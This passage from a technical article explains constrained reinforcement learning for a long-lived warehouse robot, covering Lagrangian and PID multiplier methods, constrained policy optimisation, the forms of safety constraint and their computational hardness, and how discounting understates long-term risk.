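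But it got there by taking nine trips in a row through the packing area. With these settings, $\lambda$ is the total cost so far in excess of the budget, so it cannot reach 4 until the robot has exceeded the budget by 4. The robot never makes up for this excess, which becomes small only when averaged over a great many trips.

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) shows the benefit and the drawback in a more realistic system. Early in training, the controller followed the demand for power closely but broke its temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it learned to stay within the limits and follow demand when it could. It ended with fewer violations than controllers with either small or large fixed weights.

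A larger step size would help the two-route robot, which can change its policy completely between trips. With $\eta = 10$, $\lambda$ rises to 5 after one trip. But a neural network's policy changes gradually, and Tessler and colleagues' convergence proof requires the multiplier to change ever more slowly relative to the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that an agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

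Stooke and colleagues also explain why the cost tends to swing above and below the budget during training. While the cost is over budget, $\lambda$ keeps rising, even if the cost has begun to fall. The multiplier therefore peaks as the cost returns to the budget, and pushes the cost well below it. The multiplier then falls until the cost rises back to the budget, when the penalty is weakest. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error.

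Their remedy comes from control engineering too. Writing $g$ for the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget, they set

$$\lambda = \alpha \int g\,dt + \beta\, g + \gamma_D\, \frac{dg}{dt}.$$

The first term is the usual multiplier, the second responds to the present excess, and the third responds to how fast the excess is growing. (The coefficient $\gamma_D$ is unrelated to the discount factor.) When a simulated four-legged robot learned to press buttons with a cost limit of 200, the cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary method. The new method damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances to this approach and shows that both earlier update rules are special cases of its own, though it was tested only in simulation.

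Another option is to start with a high multiplier. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in their simplest environments, the agents stayed within their cost limits but could earn substantially less reward. They add that this is not a general solution, because the multiplier may come down and the agent may then discover a dangerous, high-reward behaviour before the multiplier can rise again. Similarly, their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its costs rose sharply. An agent that keeps learning for ten years could make such a discovery at any time.

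### Why the best policy sits on the limit

The even mix uses the whole budget, and so does the best policy in any problem where the constraint rules out the policy with the highest reward. If the robot were under budget, it could take route A slightly more often and earn more reward while staying within the limit.

This leaves no margin for error. If the designers' estimate of the cost is slightly too low, the robot is over budget. If a crowded December raises the expected cost of route A from 1 to 1.4, the even mix costs 0.7 instead of 0.5 until the robot adapts. Designers who want a margin have to set the budget below what they would accept or count more things as cost. Achiam and colleagues added to the cost the estimated probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and found that this almost completely made up for the approximation errors in their method.

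### Constrained policy optimisation

That method, constrained policy optimisation, is meant to keep every policy during training close to the budget, and not only the final one. Achiam and colleagues first collect experience with the present policy $\pi_k$. They use it to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, and then choose the change that raises reward most, subject to

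$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big(A_c(s,a)\big) \le d \quad\text{and}\quad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

Here $A_c(s,a)$ is the extra cost the agent expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then returning to its current policy. The average is over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose. $D$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ limits that difference so that the estimate stays reliable. If no permitted change meets the budget, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. It recalculates the multiplier at every step, so it doesn't have to exceed the budget before the multiplier can rise.

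In the two-route example, a robot that starts on route B would take route A a little more often after each update and stop at an even mix. Unlike a penalty, the method can hold the robot there, because another step toward route A would break the constraint.

The guarantee is weaker than this suggests. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the next policy is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

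where $\epsilon$ is the largest average value of $A_c$, ignoring its sign, that the new policy's choice of action produces in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$, which may be far more than the budget itself. And the bound applies to the exact update, while the practical algorithm approximates it. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error: the limited sample of experience, the simplified formulas for reward and cost, and an approximate solution to a very large system of equations. They propose a simpler algorithm that avoids the last two.

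In the original experiments, constrained policy optimisation stayed closer to the limits than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later found the reverse on harder tasks.

### Agents that keep switching

In the long run, the two-route robot alternates between two policies, neither of which is right. If the designers stop training and keep the latest policy, they get a robot that always takes route A or one that always takes route B. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem with Lagrangian methods.

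In their example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much time as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. But if both sites have a lower reward than the base, the agent does best by returning to the base as often as possible, so it spends half its time there. If one site has the highest reward, the agent goes there and never leaves. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is as good as any other.

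One solution is to let the agent keep switching between behaviours and to make the switching part of the design. During training, the agent receives the multiplier as part of its state and learns what to do for every value of it. During operation, a simple program measures the agent's performance and keeps updating the multiplier. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen short, and when the shortfall is large enough, the agent changes its behaviour at once. An ordinary Lagrangian learner has to relearn the other behaviour each time. In one example, it took about 8,000 rounds of practice to switch after the multiplier had crossed the critical value.

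Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements by a margin, and that measurements over each period are correct on average. In a test with four regions to watch, all 100 runs met the requirements.

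*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also adjusts the multiplier after deployment. In four of its five environments, the average multiplier peaked within the first three episodes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a related method in which the state records accumulated cost and the reward changes by a limited amount as that total changes.

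The correction continues during operation, which is useful for an agent with a long life. But the guarantee covers only the average over unlimited time, so a robot could still meet it after a terrible first month. The multiplier also responds only to costs the agent has already incurred. That may be acceptable for close passes, but if the cost is striking a person, the multiplier cannot rise until the robot has struck someone.

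### When a penalty is enough

The case against penalties is much weaker for harms that must never happen. If the budget in the two-route example is zero, the only acceptable policy is to take route B every time. Any penalty weight above 4 produces that policy, so the designers don't need to find an exact value.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that this holds much more generally. They consider an agent that must never enter a failure set, and they call a state safe if some policy can keep the agent out of that set forever. From any other state, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. They show that, under conditions described below, there is a finite penalty $p^*$ for failure above which every optimal policy avoids failure from all safe states. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can, so in theory a penalty far above $p^*$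 does no harm.

The threshold comes from comparing the best doomed life with the worst safe one. Let $R$ be the highest rate at which the agent can earn reward once failure is unavoidable, $T$ the longest that it can put off failure, and $V_{\min}$ the least that the best safe policy earns from any safe state. Let $\tau$ be the time over which discounting shrinks a reward to 37 per cent of its value. A doomed agent can collect at most $R\tau(1-e^{-T/\tau})$ and then pays at least $p\,e^{-T/\tau}$. This is worse than every safe life if $p$ exceeds

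$$p^* = (R\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T/\tau} - R\tau.$$

The exponential factor matters most. When the warehouse robot is just too close to a person to stop, it can delay the collision for nearly two seconds by braking. At ten decisions a second, this delay multiplies the first term by only 1.22 if the discount factor is 0.99, but by 87 if it is 0.8, because the lower discount factor gives so little weight to what happens two seconds later.

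The threshold also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right height, regardless of speed, the threshold rose to 111 because the satellite could collect reward on its way to a crash. When the reward instead decreased with speed and fuel use, the threshold was 136. Designers who change the reward may therefore need a larger penalty, even if the danger is the same.

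The theorem requires that the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, and that there is an upper limit on how long a doomed agent can delay failure. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to systems with random disturbances if there are still states from which the agent can rule out failure, but such states may not exist. If a packer could step out from behind a shelf so suddenly that even a slow robot would hit them, every policy that moves the robot carries some risk, and under a finite penalty the agent again trades deliveries against injuries.

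The result also does not hold when the designers allow some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example, much like the one with two routes, in which the only penalty that could produce the right policy makes every policy equally good, from never failing to always failing. The proof also does not cover policies that are neural networks, because updating a network's estimates for dangerous states also changes its estimates for safe ones. Whether a finite penalty is enough for such agents is an open question. Very large penalties can also make it harder for these agents to explore and learn, so the theoretical advice to choose a huge penalty may not work in practice.

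### Does a constraint only move the problem?

Cost functions can have gaps too, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where alignment means getting an agent to do what its users intend. For example, a cost that counts contact only with people who are moving or standing misses a packer kneeling still to read a label. If the quickest route passes through that spot, the robot can hit the packer, gain from the shorter route, and stay within a cost budget of zero.

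They reply that constraints are compatible with other work on the problem. Researchers who learn rewards from human judgements can learn costs in the same way. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and helps agents meet them more reliably.

The objection is right that a constraint cannot correct a bad cost function. An agent whose safety budget limits its reward has a strong incentive to find harms that the cost function omits. But keeping the reward and the cost separate has practical benefits. When they are combined in a weighted sum, an error in the reward can also undo the safety requirement, as when a higher reward for route A sent the robot back among the packers. A constraint lets designers correct the reward without choosing a new safety weight, and someone who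 knows nothing about the reward can check whether the list of costs is complete.

### A robot that learned from constraints alone

In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) took the idea further by training a robot without a reward. The robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from a random starting pose. At the end of the attempt, each of twelve joint positions had to be within a thousandth of a radian or a metre of its target, and the body had to be level. The robot was never allowed to fall over, touch the floor with its body or swing a leg faster than 2 radians a second. A Lagrangian method weighted all these requirements automatically.

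The simulated robot learned to reach the upright pose, and the real one then stood up with the same policy and no further training. Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-designed rewards, and none of them got the robot to the target pose. They don't claim that no reward could have worked. The comparison is also not quite equal, because the constraints covered floor contact and tilt, which the five rewards left out.

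In this study, the constraints cover what the robot must do as well as what it must avoid. "Stand up by the end of the attempt" is a task, but the deadline makes it a requirement, because the robot has clearly failed if it isn't standing by then. The designers could write each limit in radians or metres, or as a probability, without knowing how much reward it was worth.

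## The main forms of constraint and what each permits

Designers who agree on a cost and a budget can still want different things from the robot. "At most ten close passes a shift" could mean ten on average, more than ten on at most one shift in a hundred, or never more than ten. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common forms of constraint and proves how some of them relate. Two of them differ only in whether the limit can change over time, so this section treats them as one, leaving six. The six run roughly from weakest to strictest, though in some pairs neither form is always stricter.

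In the formulas below, a run is one eight-hour shift of $T = 288{,}000$ decisions, and $c_t \ge 0$ is the cost at decision $t$. The formulas omit discounting.

### Limits on averages and probabilities

The weakest form is a limit on expected cumulative cost, as in the standard CMDP:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big) \le d.$$

This limits the total cost of a shift, averaged over all the shifts the robot might have. Suppose the cost counts close passes, as before, and the budget is 10. A robot that makes no close passes on 99 shifts out of 100 and 1,000 on the other averages exactly 10 per shift, so it meets the constraint.

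A limit on expected visits to unsafe states is a special case with a simpler cost. Designers name a set $U$ of unsafe states and limit the average number of decisions that the robot spends in it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(s_t \in U)\Big) \le d,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the warehouse, $U$ could be a lane reserved for forklifts. The designers only have to mark the lane on a map, without grading how harmful each action is. A budget of 0.03 would allow the robot one three-second visit, which is 30 decisions, every thousand shifts.

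A joint chance constraint limits the probability of entering the lane at all:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta.$$

The constraint is "joint" because it covers all the decisions of a shift together. With $\delta = 0.001$, the robot may enter the lane on one shift in a thousand, or about five of the 5,000 shifts in its ten years. How long the robot stays in the lane doesn't matter, so once it has entered, this constraint gives it no reason to leave.

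Other chance constraints limit the probability that total cost exceeds the budget, again without limiting the size of the excess. A constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes that size into account by limiting the average cost of the worst runs. Suppose the robot has no close passes on 95 per cent of shifts, 10 on 4 per cent and 100 on 1 per cent. The average is 1.4 and the chance of more than 10 is 1 per cent, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of shifts is 28, so a CVaR limit of 10 at that level would reject this robot.

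Designers can also limit the expected cost at each step:

$$\mathbb{E}(c_t) \le d_t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Suppose the cost is the robot's speed near people, as a fraction of its top speed, and the limit is 0.1 for most of the shift but 0.02 at lunchtime, when the aisles are full. The robot can no longer make up for driving fast at lunchtime by driving slowly during the rest of the shift. But each limit applies to an average over shifts, so a robot that stands still at 12.15 on 98 days out of 100 and drives at full speed among the packers on the other two meets the limit for that moment.

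### Limits on every run

An almost-sure limit on cumulative cost applies to each shift separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le d\Big) = 1.$$

With a budget of 10, the robot never has more than ten close passes in a shift. It therefore needs a way to avoid any more after the tenth, such as standing still. At full speed it takes up to twenty decisions to stop, so it has to start slowing down before the tenth close pass.

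The last of the six is an almost-sure limit at each step:

$$\mathbb{P}(c_t \le d_t) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the cost is again speed near people and the limit is 0.15, the robot never exceeds 0.3 metres per second near a person, on any shift. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such a limit often amounts to a list of permitted actions for each state and time. The agent then only has to choose from the list, provided it never reaches a state where the list is empty. Invariant safe sets address this condition.

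A limit on the cost of each step does not limit the total cost. For example, a robot that always moves near people at the permitted speed still accumulates a cost of 43,200 in a shift. Designers who care about both the worst moment and the total need both kinds of limit.

Wachi and colleagues note that the almost-sure forms usually make an agent safer but reduce its reward. The form also affects when the agent becomes safe. In their survey, methods that guarantee safety during training typically limit the cost at each step, while methods that limit total cost usually aim for safety after training has converged.

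### How the forms relate

A limit on expected visits also limits the probability of any visit. Let $N$ be the number of decisions that the robot spends in the forklift lane during a shift. On a shift without a visit, $N$ is 0, and on any other shift it is at least 1. The average of $N$ is therefore at least as large as the share of shifts with a visit:

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}(N).$$

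Designers who want the robot to enter the lane on at most one shift in a thousand can set a budget of 0.001 expected visits per shift and use any method for ordinary CMDPs. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because every policy that stays within the budget also meets the original constraint. They take the argument from a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on planning for space robots.

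The substitute also rejects some acceptable policies. If every visit lasts three seconds, each counts 30 times, so a budget of 0.001 allows a visit on only one shift in 30,000. The argument also fails with discounting. If $\gamma = 0.999$ and the robot is certain to cross the lane for one decision after 10,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes, its expected discounted count is 0.00005, which is below the budget.

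The designers can avoid the first problem by recording the first entry in the state, as they would a press of the stop button, and counting only that entry. $N$ is then always 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of a visit. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also turns the joint chance constraint into an expected-cost one. Dynamic programming, the standard method of solving an MDP backwards from the end, cannot be used directly with the original constraint, which depends on the whole run, but it works on the converted problem.

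Wachi and colleagues also convert a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. Let

$$\eta_t = d - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} c_k$$

be the budget left before decision $t$. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within $d$ exactly when $c_t \le \eta_t$ at every decision. A robot with a budget of 10 that has already had seven close passes may have three more. This turns an almost-sure limit on the total into an almost-sure limit at each step. But the designers cannot write these limits down in advance, because they depend on what has happened so far in the shift.

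Wachi and colleagues make the same conversion for averages, where it is less useful. Suppose a run has two decisions and a budget of 1. One policy uses the whole budget on the first decision, another uses it on the second, and both are feasible. Fixed limits that permit both policies must be at least 1 at each decision, so they also permit a policy with a total cost of 2. The conversion therefore works only if the limits change with the policy.

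### Anytime constraints

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, made the first formal study of a constraint that applies to the running total. An anytime constraint requires that accumulated cost never exceed the budget at any moment, almost surely:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \le d \text{ for every } t \le T\Big) = 1.$$

If costs are never negative, the running total can only rise, so an anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total for the shift. The two differ when the agent can regain budget. Suppose the cost is the battery charge the robot uses, recharging is a negative cost, and the budget is one full battery. A plan that uses 120 per cent of a charge and then recharges by 50 per cent ends the shift at 70 per cent, which is within the budget. But the robot would run flat in an aisle before it reached the charger. McMahan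 and Zhu make the same point about cars: "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". An anytime constraint rules this plan out because the running total exceeds the budget before the robot recharges.

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "anytime" in another sense, for an algorithm whose policy meets an expected-cost limit, with a stated confidence, at every round of training.

### Why the robot must remember what it has spent

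A policy that depends only on the current state is enough for an expected-cost constraint, but McMahan and Zhu give an example in which such a policy fails badly for an anytime constraint.

In a warehouse version, the robot has a budget of one close pass per trip. On half of all trips, a packer steps into its path on the way out, whatever the robot does, and this counts as one close pass. On the way back, the robot can take a shortcut that earns a reward of 10 but involves one close pass, or a long route that involves no close pass and earns no reward.

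A robot that remembers the outward journey takes the shortcut only when it has not yet spent its budget, and earns 5 per trip on average. A robot that sees only its current position cannot tell whether it has already met a packer, so if it ever takes the shortcut, it will sometimes spend 2 and exceed its budget. It must therefore always take the long route, which earns nothing. The difference between the two robots' earnings grows without limit as the reward for the shortcut increases.

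The robot doesn't have to remember everything that has happened. McMahan and Zhu show that the running total is enough, because two histories that lead to the same state with the same total leave the robot with the same options. They therefore replace the state $s$ with the pair $(s, \bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the cost so far. The enlarged problem works as follows:

1. The robot starts at $(s_0, 0)$, with nothing spent.
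2. In $(s, \bar c)$ it may take an action only if the highest cost that the action could incur would keep the total within the budget.
3. After the action, the robot moves to a new state $s'$, incurs some cost $c$, and is now at $(s', \bar c + c)$.
4. Rewards are the same as before.

This is an ordinary MDP with a restricted choice of actions, and any standard algorithm can solve it. The restriction in the second step looks only one decision ahead, so the robot could still reach a point where no action is permitted. The algorithm gives such dead ends a value of minus infinity, which makes the best policy avoid them. If a free action is always available, there are no dead ends.

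The best policy here never has to choose at random, unlike the best policy under an expected-cost budget. When a policy picks at random among several actions, all of them must be within the budget, so it can instead pick the one with the highest expected reward.

The second step requires the designers to know the highest cost each action could incur, but not how likely that cost is. If they miss a possible outcome, or a later change in the warehouse creates a new one, the guarantee does not hold.

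### The bad runs that weaker forms allow

McMahan and Zhu also ask how far a policy that is optimal under a weaker constraint can exceed the budget. In their example, the agent first incurs a cost of $d/(2\delta)$ with probability $\delta$, whatever it does, and nothing otherwise. The average of this cost is $d/2$. The agent can then take an action that earns a reward and costs $d$. Under an expected-cost budget of $d$, it has $d/2$ left on average, so it does best to take the action half the time. With probability $\delta/2$ it incurs both costs, for a total of

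$$\frac{d}{2\delta} + d.$$

When $\delta = 0.01$, one run in 200 reaches 51 times the budget. If each run is one trip and the robot makes sixty trips an hour, this happens about every three hours and twenty minutes.

The example shows how bad a single run can be under an expected-cost constraint, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two constraints. When $\delta$ is below one half, the first cost alone exceeds the budget, so no policy can meet an anytime constraint.

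To make the comparison fair, suppose instead that the budget is one close pass per trip and the robot can choose how to leave. Leaving by the loading dock earns 6, but on one trip in a hundred the dock is crowded and the robot makes 50 close passes there. Leaving by a side door earns nothing and involves no close passes. On the way back, the shortcut again earns 10 and involves one close pass.

Under an anytime constraint, the robot always uses the side door and takes the shortcut. It earns 10 per trip and never exceeds the budget. Under an expected-cost constraint, it always uses the dock, at an average cost of 0.5, and takes the shortcut half the time. It earns 11 per trip, but on one trip in 200 it has 51 close passes.

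Now suppose the constraint limits the probability of exceeding the budget to 1 per cent. The robot can use the dock and the shortcut on every trip and earn the maximum of 16. It exceeds the budget only when the dock is crowded, which happens on one trip in a hundred, so it exactly meets the constraint. It has 51 close passes on each of those trips, and it would behave the same way if the crowded dock caused 5,000. Here the chance constraint permits more harm than the expected-cost constraint, although it comes later in the usual order.

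Designers cannot fix this by lowering the expected-cost budget. The dock yields a reward of 12 per unit of expected cost and the shortcut only 10, so the robot allocates any budget above zero to the dock first and sometimes meets the crowd. With a budget of zero, it never meets the crowd but earns no reward. McMahan and Zhu prove that tightening a weaker constraint until it is safe enough can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

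Under an anytime constraint, a tiny change in cost can completely change the best policy. If the shortcut costs 1.01 instead of 1, the robot with the anytime constraint can never take it, and its reward falls from 10 to 0. The robot with the expected-cost constraint takes the shortcut slightly less often, and its reward is still about 10.95. Over ten years, sensors drift and designers revise their estimates, so a budget that exactly fits the robot's work on the first day may later stop it from working at all.

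### Limiting future cost

An anytime constraint depends on what the agent has already spent. Gan and Mandal limit what it can expect to spend from now on. They require that after every history $h$ that the policy could produce, ending in state $s_t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} c_k \;\Big|\; h\Big) \le \theta(s_t),$$

where $\theta(s_t)$ is the limit for that state. They call this a subprocess constraint, because it treats the rest of the run as a process of its own, which must meet the same requirement as one that starts afresh.

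An ordinary CMDP constraint applies only from the starting state, so a robot can offset a dangerous afternoon with a quiet morning. It can also enter a narrow, crowded aisle where it expects many close passes, as long as it rarely does so. A subprocess constraint rules out both. But it renews the budget at every decision, so it doesn't limit the total cost the robot accumulates over its life.

Under this form, the agent also needs memory. In Gan and Mandal's example, a trip starts with equal probability in one of two places, both of which lead to the same junction. There, the agent can take an action that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at one starting place and 1 at the other. An agent that sees only the junction can never take the action, because it might have come from the stricter place, but an agent that remembers where it started can take it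 on the half of its trips that start at the other place.

Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no method can do it quickly in every case. The problem is easier when the policy can use memory. Gan and Mandal give an algorithm for this case whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Its policy comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. The agent stores only a target for future reward and future cost, which it updates after each step, rather than its whole history.

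### How hard the strict forms are to compute

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard too, even with a single state, two actions and no randomness. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. A robot that knows the reward and battery use of each job faces the same problem when it decides which jobs to accept on one battery charge.

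With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. For example, a robot might have to put each parcel on one of two trolleys, each of which can carry exactly half the total weight. It can stay within both limits only by dividing the parcels into two groups of equal weight, which is another classic hard problem.

These results concern the worst case, and the difficulty depends on how many running totals are possible. Close passes are counted in whole numbers, so a budget of 10 allows only eleven totals, and the enlarged problem has at most eleven times as many states as the original. With finely graded costs, the number of possible totals can double at every decision. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on a test with only 15 decisions.

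They therefore also give an approximate method, which rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget, but its true cost may exceed the budget by up to one unit per decision. The method solved test problems with 100 decisions in about two seconds when the permitted excess was 10 per cent, and in less than a thousandth of a second when it was 100 per cent.

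Designers who cannot accept any excess can run the same method with a smaller budget, so that the total stays within the real budget. In theory this could lose a lot of reward, because the best achievable reward can drop suddenly when the budget shrinks. In tests with up to 50 decisions, the two versions earned similar rewards.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives a method that keeps exactly to the budget and loses only a little reward. It sets a target for reward and looks for the lowest-cost policy that reaches it. It can then round rewards instead of costs, so rounding errors affect the reward but never break the budget. This works for one almost-sure or anytime constraint, if the rewards are not too large or are never negative. McMahan points out that no such method can exist for chance constraints or for several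 constraints at once, unless these hard problems turn out to be easy.

A year later, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covered those cases by letting the agent slightly exceed its limits. The agent carries an allowance for future cost and, at each decision, divides it among the states that might come next. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint, the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by $\varepsilon$. This was the first polynomial-time method for chance constraints, which researchers had introduced more than a decade earlier.

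The method can also combine different forms of constraint. A plain-language summary of the same paper gives the example of a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, an expected-cost constraint on carbon dioxide, and a chance constraint on wear and tear.

A polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. The running time of the 2024 method grows with the seventh power of the number of decisions, and for a shift of 288,000 decisions that factor alone is about $10^{38}$. In the 2025 method, the power is 7 for one constraint and 19 for three. If the number of constraints grows with the problem, even coming close to meeting them all is NP-hard. Long-lived robots will therefore need costs with few possible totals. Whole-number costs also make a small excess harmless under an almost-sure or anytime constraint, because a whole-number total that can exceed a budget of 10 by at most 0.5 can't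 exceed it at all.

The running times above are for planning with a known model of the environment. An agent without one can apply any standard learning algorithm to the enlarged problem, but McMahan and Zhu leave open how it could stay within the budget while learning. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) study how much data an agent needs to learn a policy that keeps total cost within a budget with high probability. They add the remaining budget to the state, round the initial budget down and round every cost up, so that the rounded budget never lasts longer than the real one. The agent can then work backwards to calculate the probability of running out of budget, and use the same data to check every candidate policy.

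The amount of data needed for safety grows with $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some policy stays below the permitted probability of violation. Lu and Yi prove that in the worst case no method can do much better. The margin cannot exceed the permitted probability, so for a limit of one in a thousand, their guarantee requires at least a million simulated moves for each state and action, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and further factors. The guarantee also assumes that some planner can find the best policy among those that pass the check, and finding that policy is the computationally hard part.

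Much of the computational difficulty comes from adding up costs over a run. An almost-sure limit at each step is very strict but easy to compute, because the agent only needs to exclude forbidden actions. The table assumes a known model with finitely many states, and budgets and permitted probabilities above zero.

| Form of constraint | What it rules out on a single run | What it takes to compute a policy |
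|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | Nothing | A linear program |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Nothing | A linear program |
| Joint chance constraint on unsafe states | Nothing | A linear program, once the state records whether a visit has happened |
| Chance constraint on total cost | Nothing | NP-hard; polynomial time if the budget and the probability may be slightly exceeded |
| Conditional value at risk | Nothing | The state must include the cost so far |
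| Expected cost at each step | Nothing | A linear program with a separate limit for each decision |
| Subprocess constraint | Nothing, though the agent may never enter a situation where expected future cost is above the limit | NP-hard without memory; polynomial time with memory and a small excess |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | A total above the budget at the end of the run | NP-hard; with one constraint, polynomial time for nearly the best reward |
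| Anytime constraint | A total above the budget at any moment | As for almost-sure cumulative cost |
| Almost-sure limit at each step | Any single cost above the limit, but not a large total | An ordinary MDP without the forbidden actions |

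## How discounting and small risks add up over a long life

The warehouse robot works about 5,000 shifts in ten years. A constraint that looks strict for one shift can permit a great deal of harm over all of them, because discounting gives later harm almost no weight and a negligible risk per shift can become a near certainty over thousands of shifts.

### Harm that discounting hides

The standard CMDP discounts cost in the same way as reward, so a cost at decision $t$ counts for only $\gamma^t$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the budget for striking a person is 0.001. If the robot is certain to hit someone after 100 seconds, which is 1,000 decisions, the discounted cost is

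$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

well within the budget. Any single collision more than 69 seconds away would pass. The robot could even behave perfectly for two minutes and then strike someone at every decision for ten years, at a discounted cost of about 0.0006.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted cost equals the expected total cost of a robot that has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down permanently after each decision. Such a robot makes 100 decisions on average, which takes ten seconds, so a budget on the discounted cost limits only the total cost expected over a life that averages ten seconds.

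Researchers discount costs mainly because it makes the calculation easier. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a measure of perpetual safety and a discounted version of it, and calls the discounted version especially convenient because it is the fixed point of an update rule. But discounted risk can never exceed true risk, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) points out, so any error understates the risk. The paper suggests that an agent could keep both estimates, learning with the discounted one and using the true one to decide when to stop trading safety for reward.

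Another common shortcut converts a permitted rate of dangerous actions into a discounted budget by dividing it by $1-\gamma$. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), a limit of 10 per cent becomes a budget of 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The conversion assumes that dangerous actions occur evenly over time. A robot that is careful for 23 seconds and then acts dangerously at every decision also stays within that budget.

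A subprocess constraint, which applies the limit again at every decision, would catch the collision at 100 seconds as it came closer. But it still allows a small, steady risk. If the robot has a probability $p$ of striking someone at each decision, its discounted cost is always $100p$. A limit of 0.001 therefore permits $p = 0.00001$, or one strike every 2 hours and 47 minutes on average.

In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) consider how tight a discounted constraint would need to be to keep the agent in a safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. Discounting gives every decision up to time $T$ a weight of at least $\gamma^T$. If the expected discounted number of unsafe decisions is at most $\gamma^T\delta$, the expected undiscounted number up to $T$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The probability of any unsafe decision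 up to $T$ is then also at most $\delta$.

This guarantee ends at $T$, and it requires a policy whose risk of ever failing is at most $\gamma^T(1-\gamma)\,\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping risk below one in a thousand for just 100 seconds requires a policy whose risk of ever failing is at most $4 \times 10^{-10}$. Designers could choose a $\gamma$ closer to 1, but for a ten-year life even the best choice requires a policy with a risk of no more than about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$.

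### Totals and averages over a whole life

The obvious remedy is to stop discounting costs, so that a collision in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first minute. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, set a limit on total damage over an unlimited time, which the agent must respect with probability one. The agent remembers how much of this budget is left, as it would under an anytime constraint. For each state and action, they calculate the smallest budget that makes the action safe:

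$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big(\text{damage}(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big).$$

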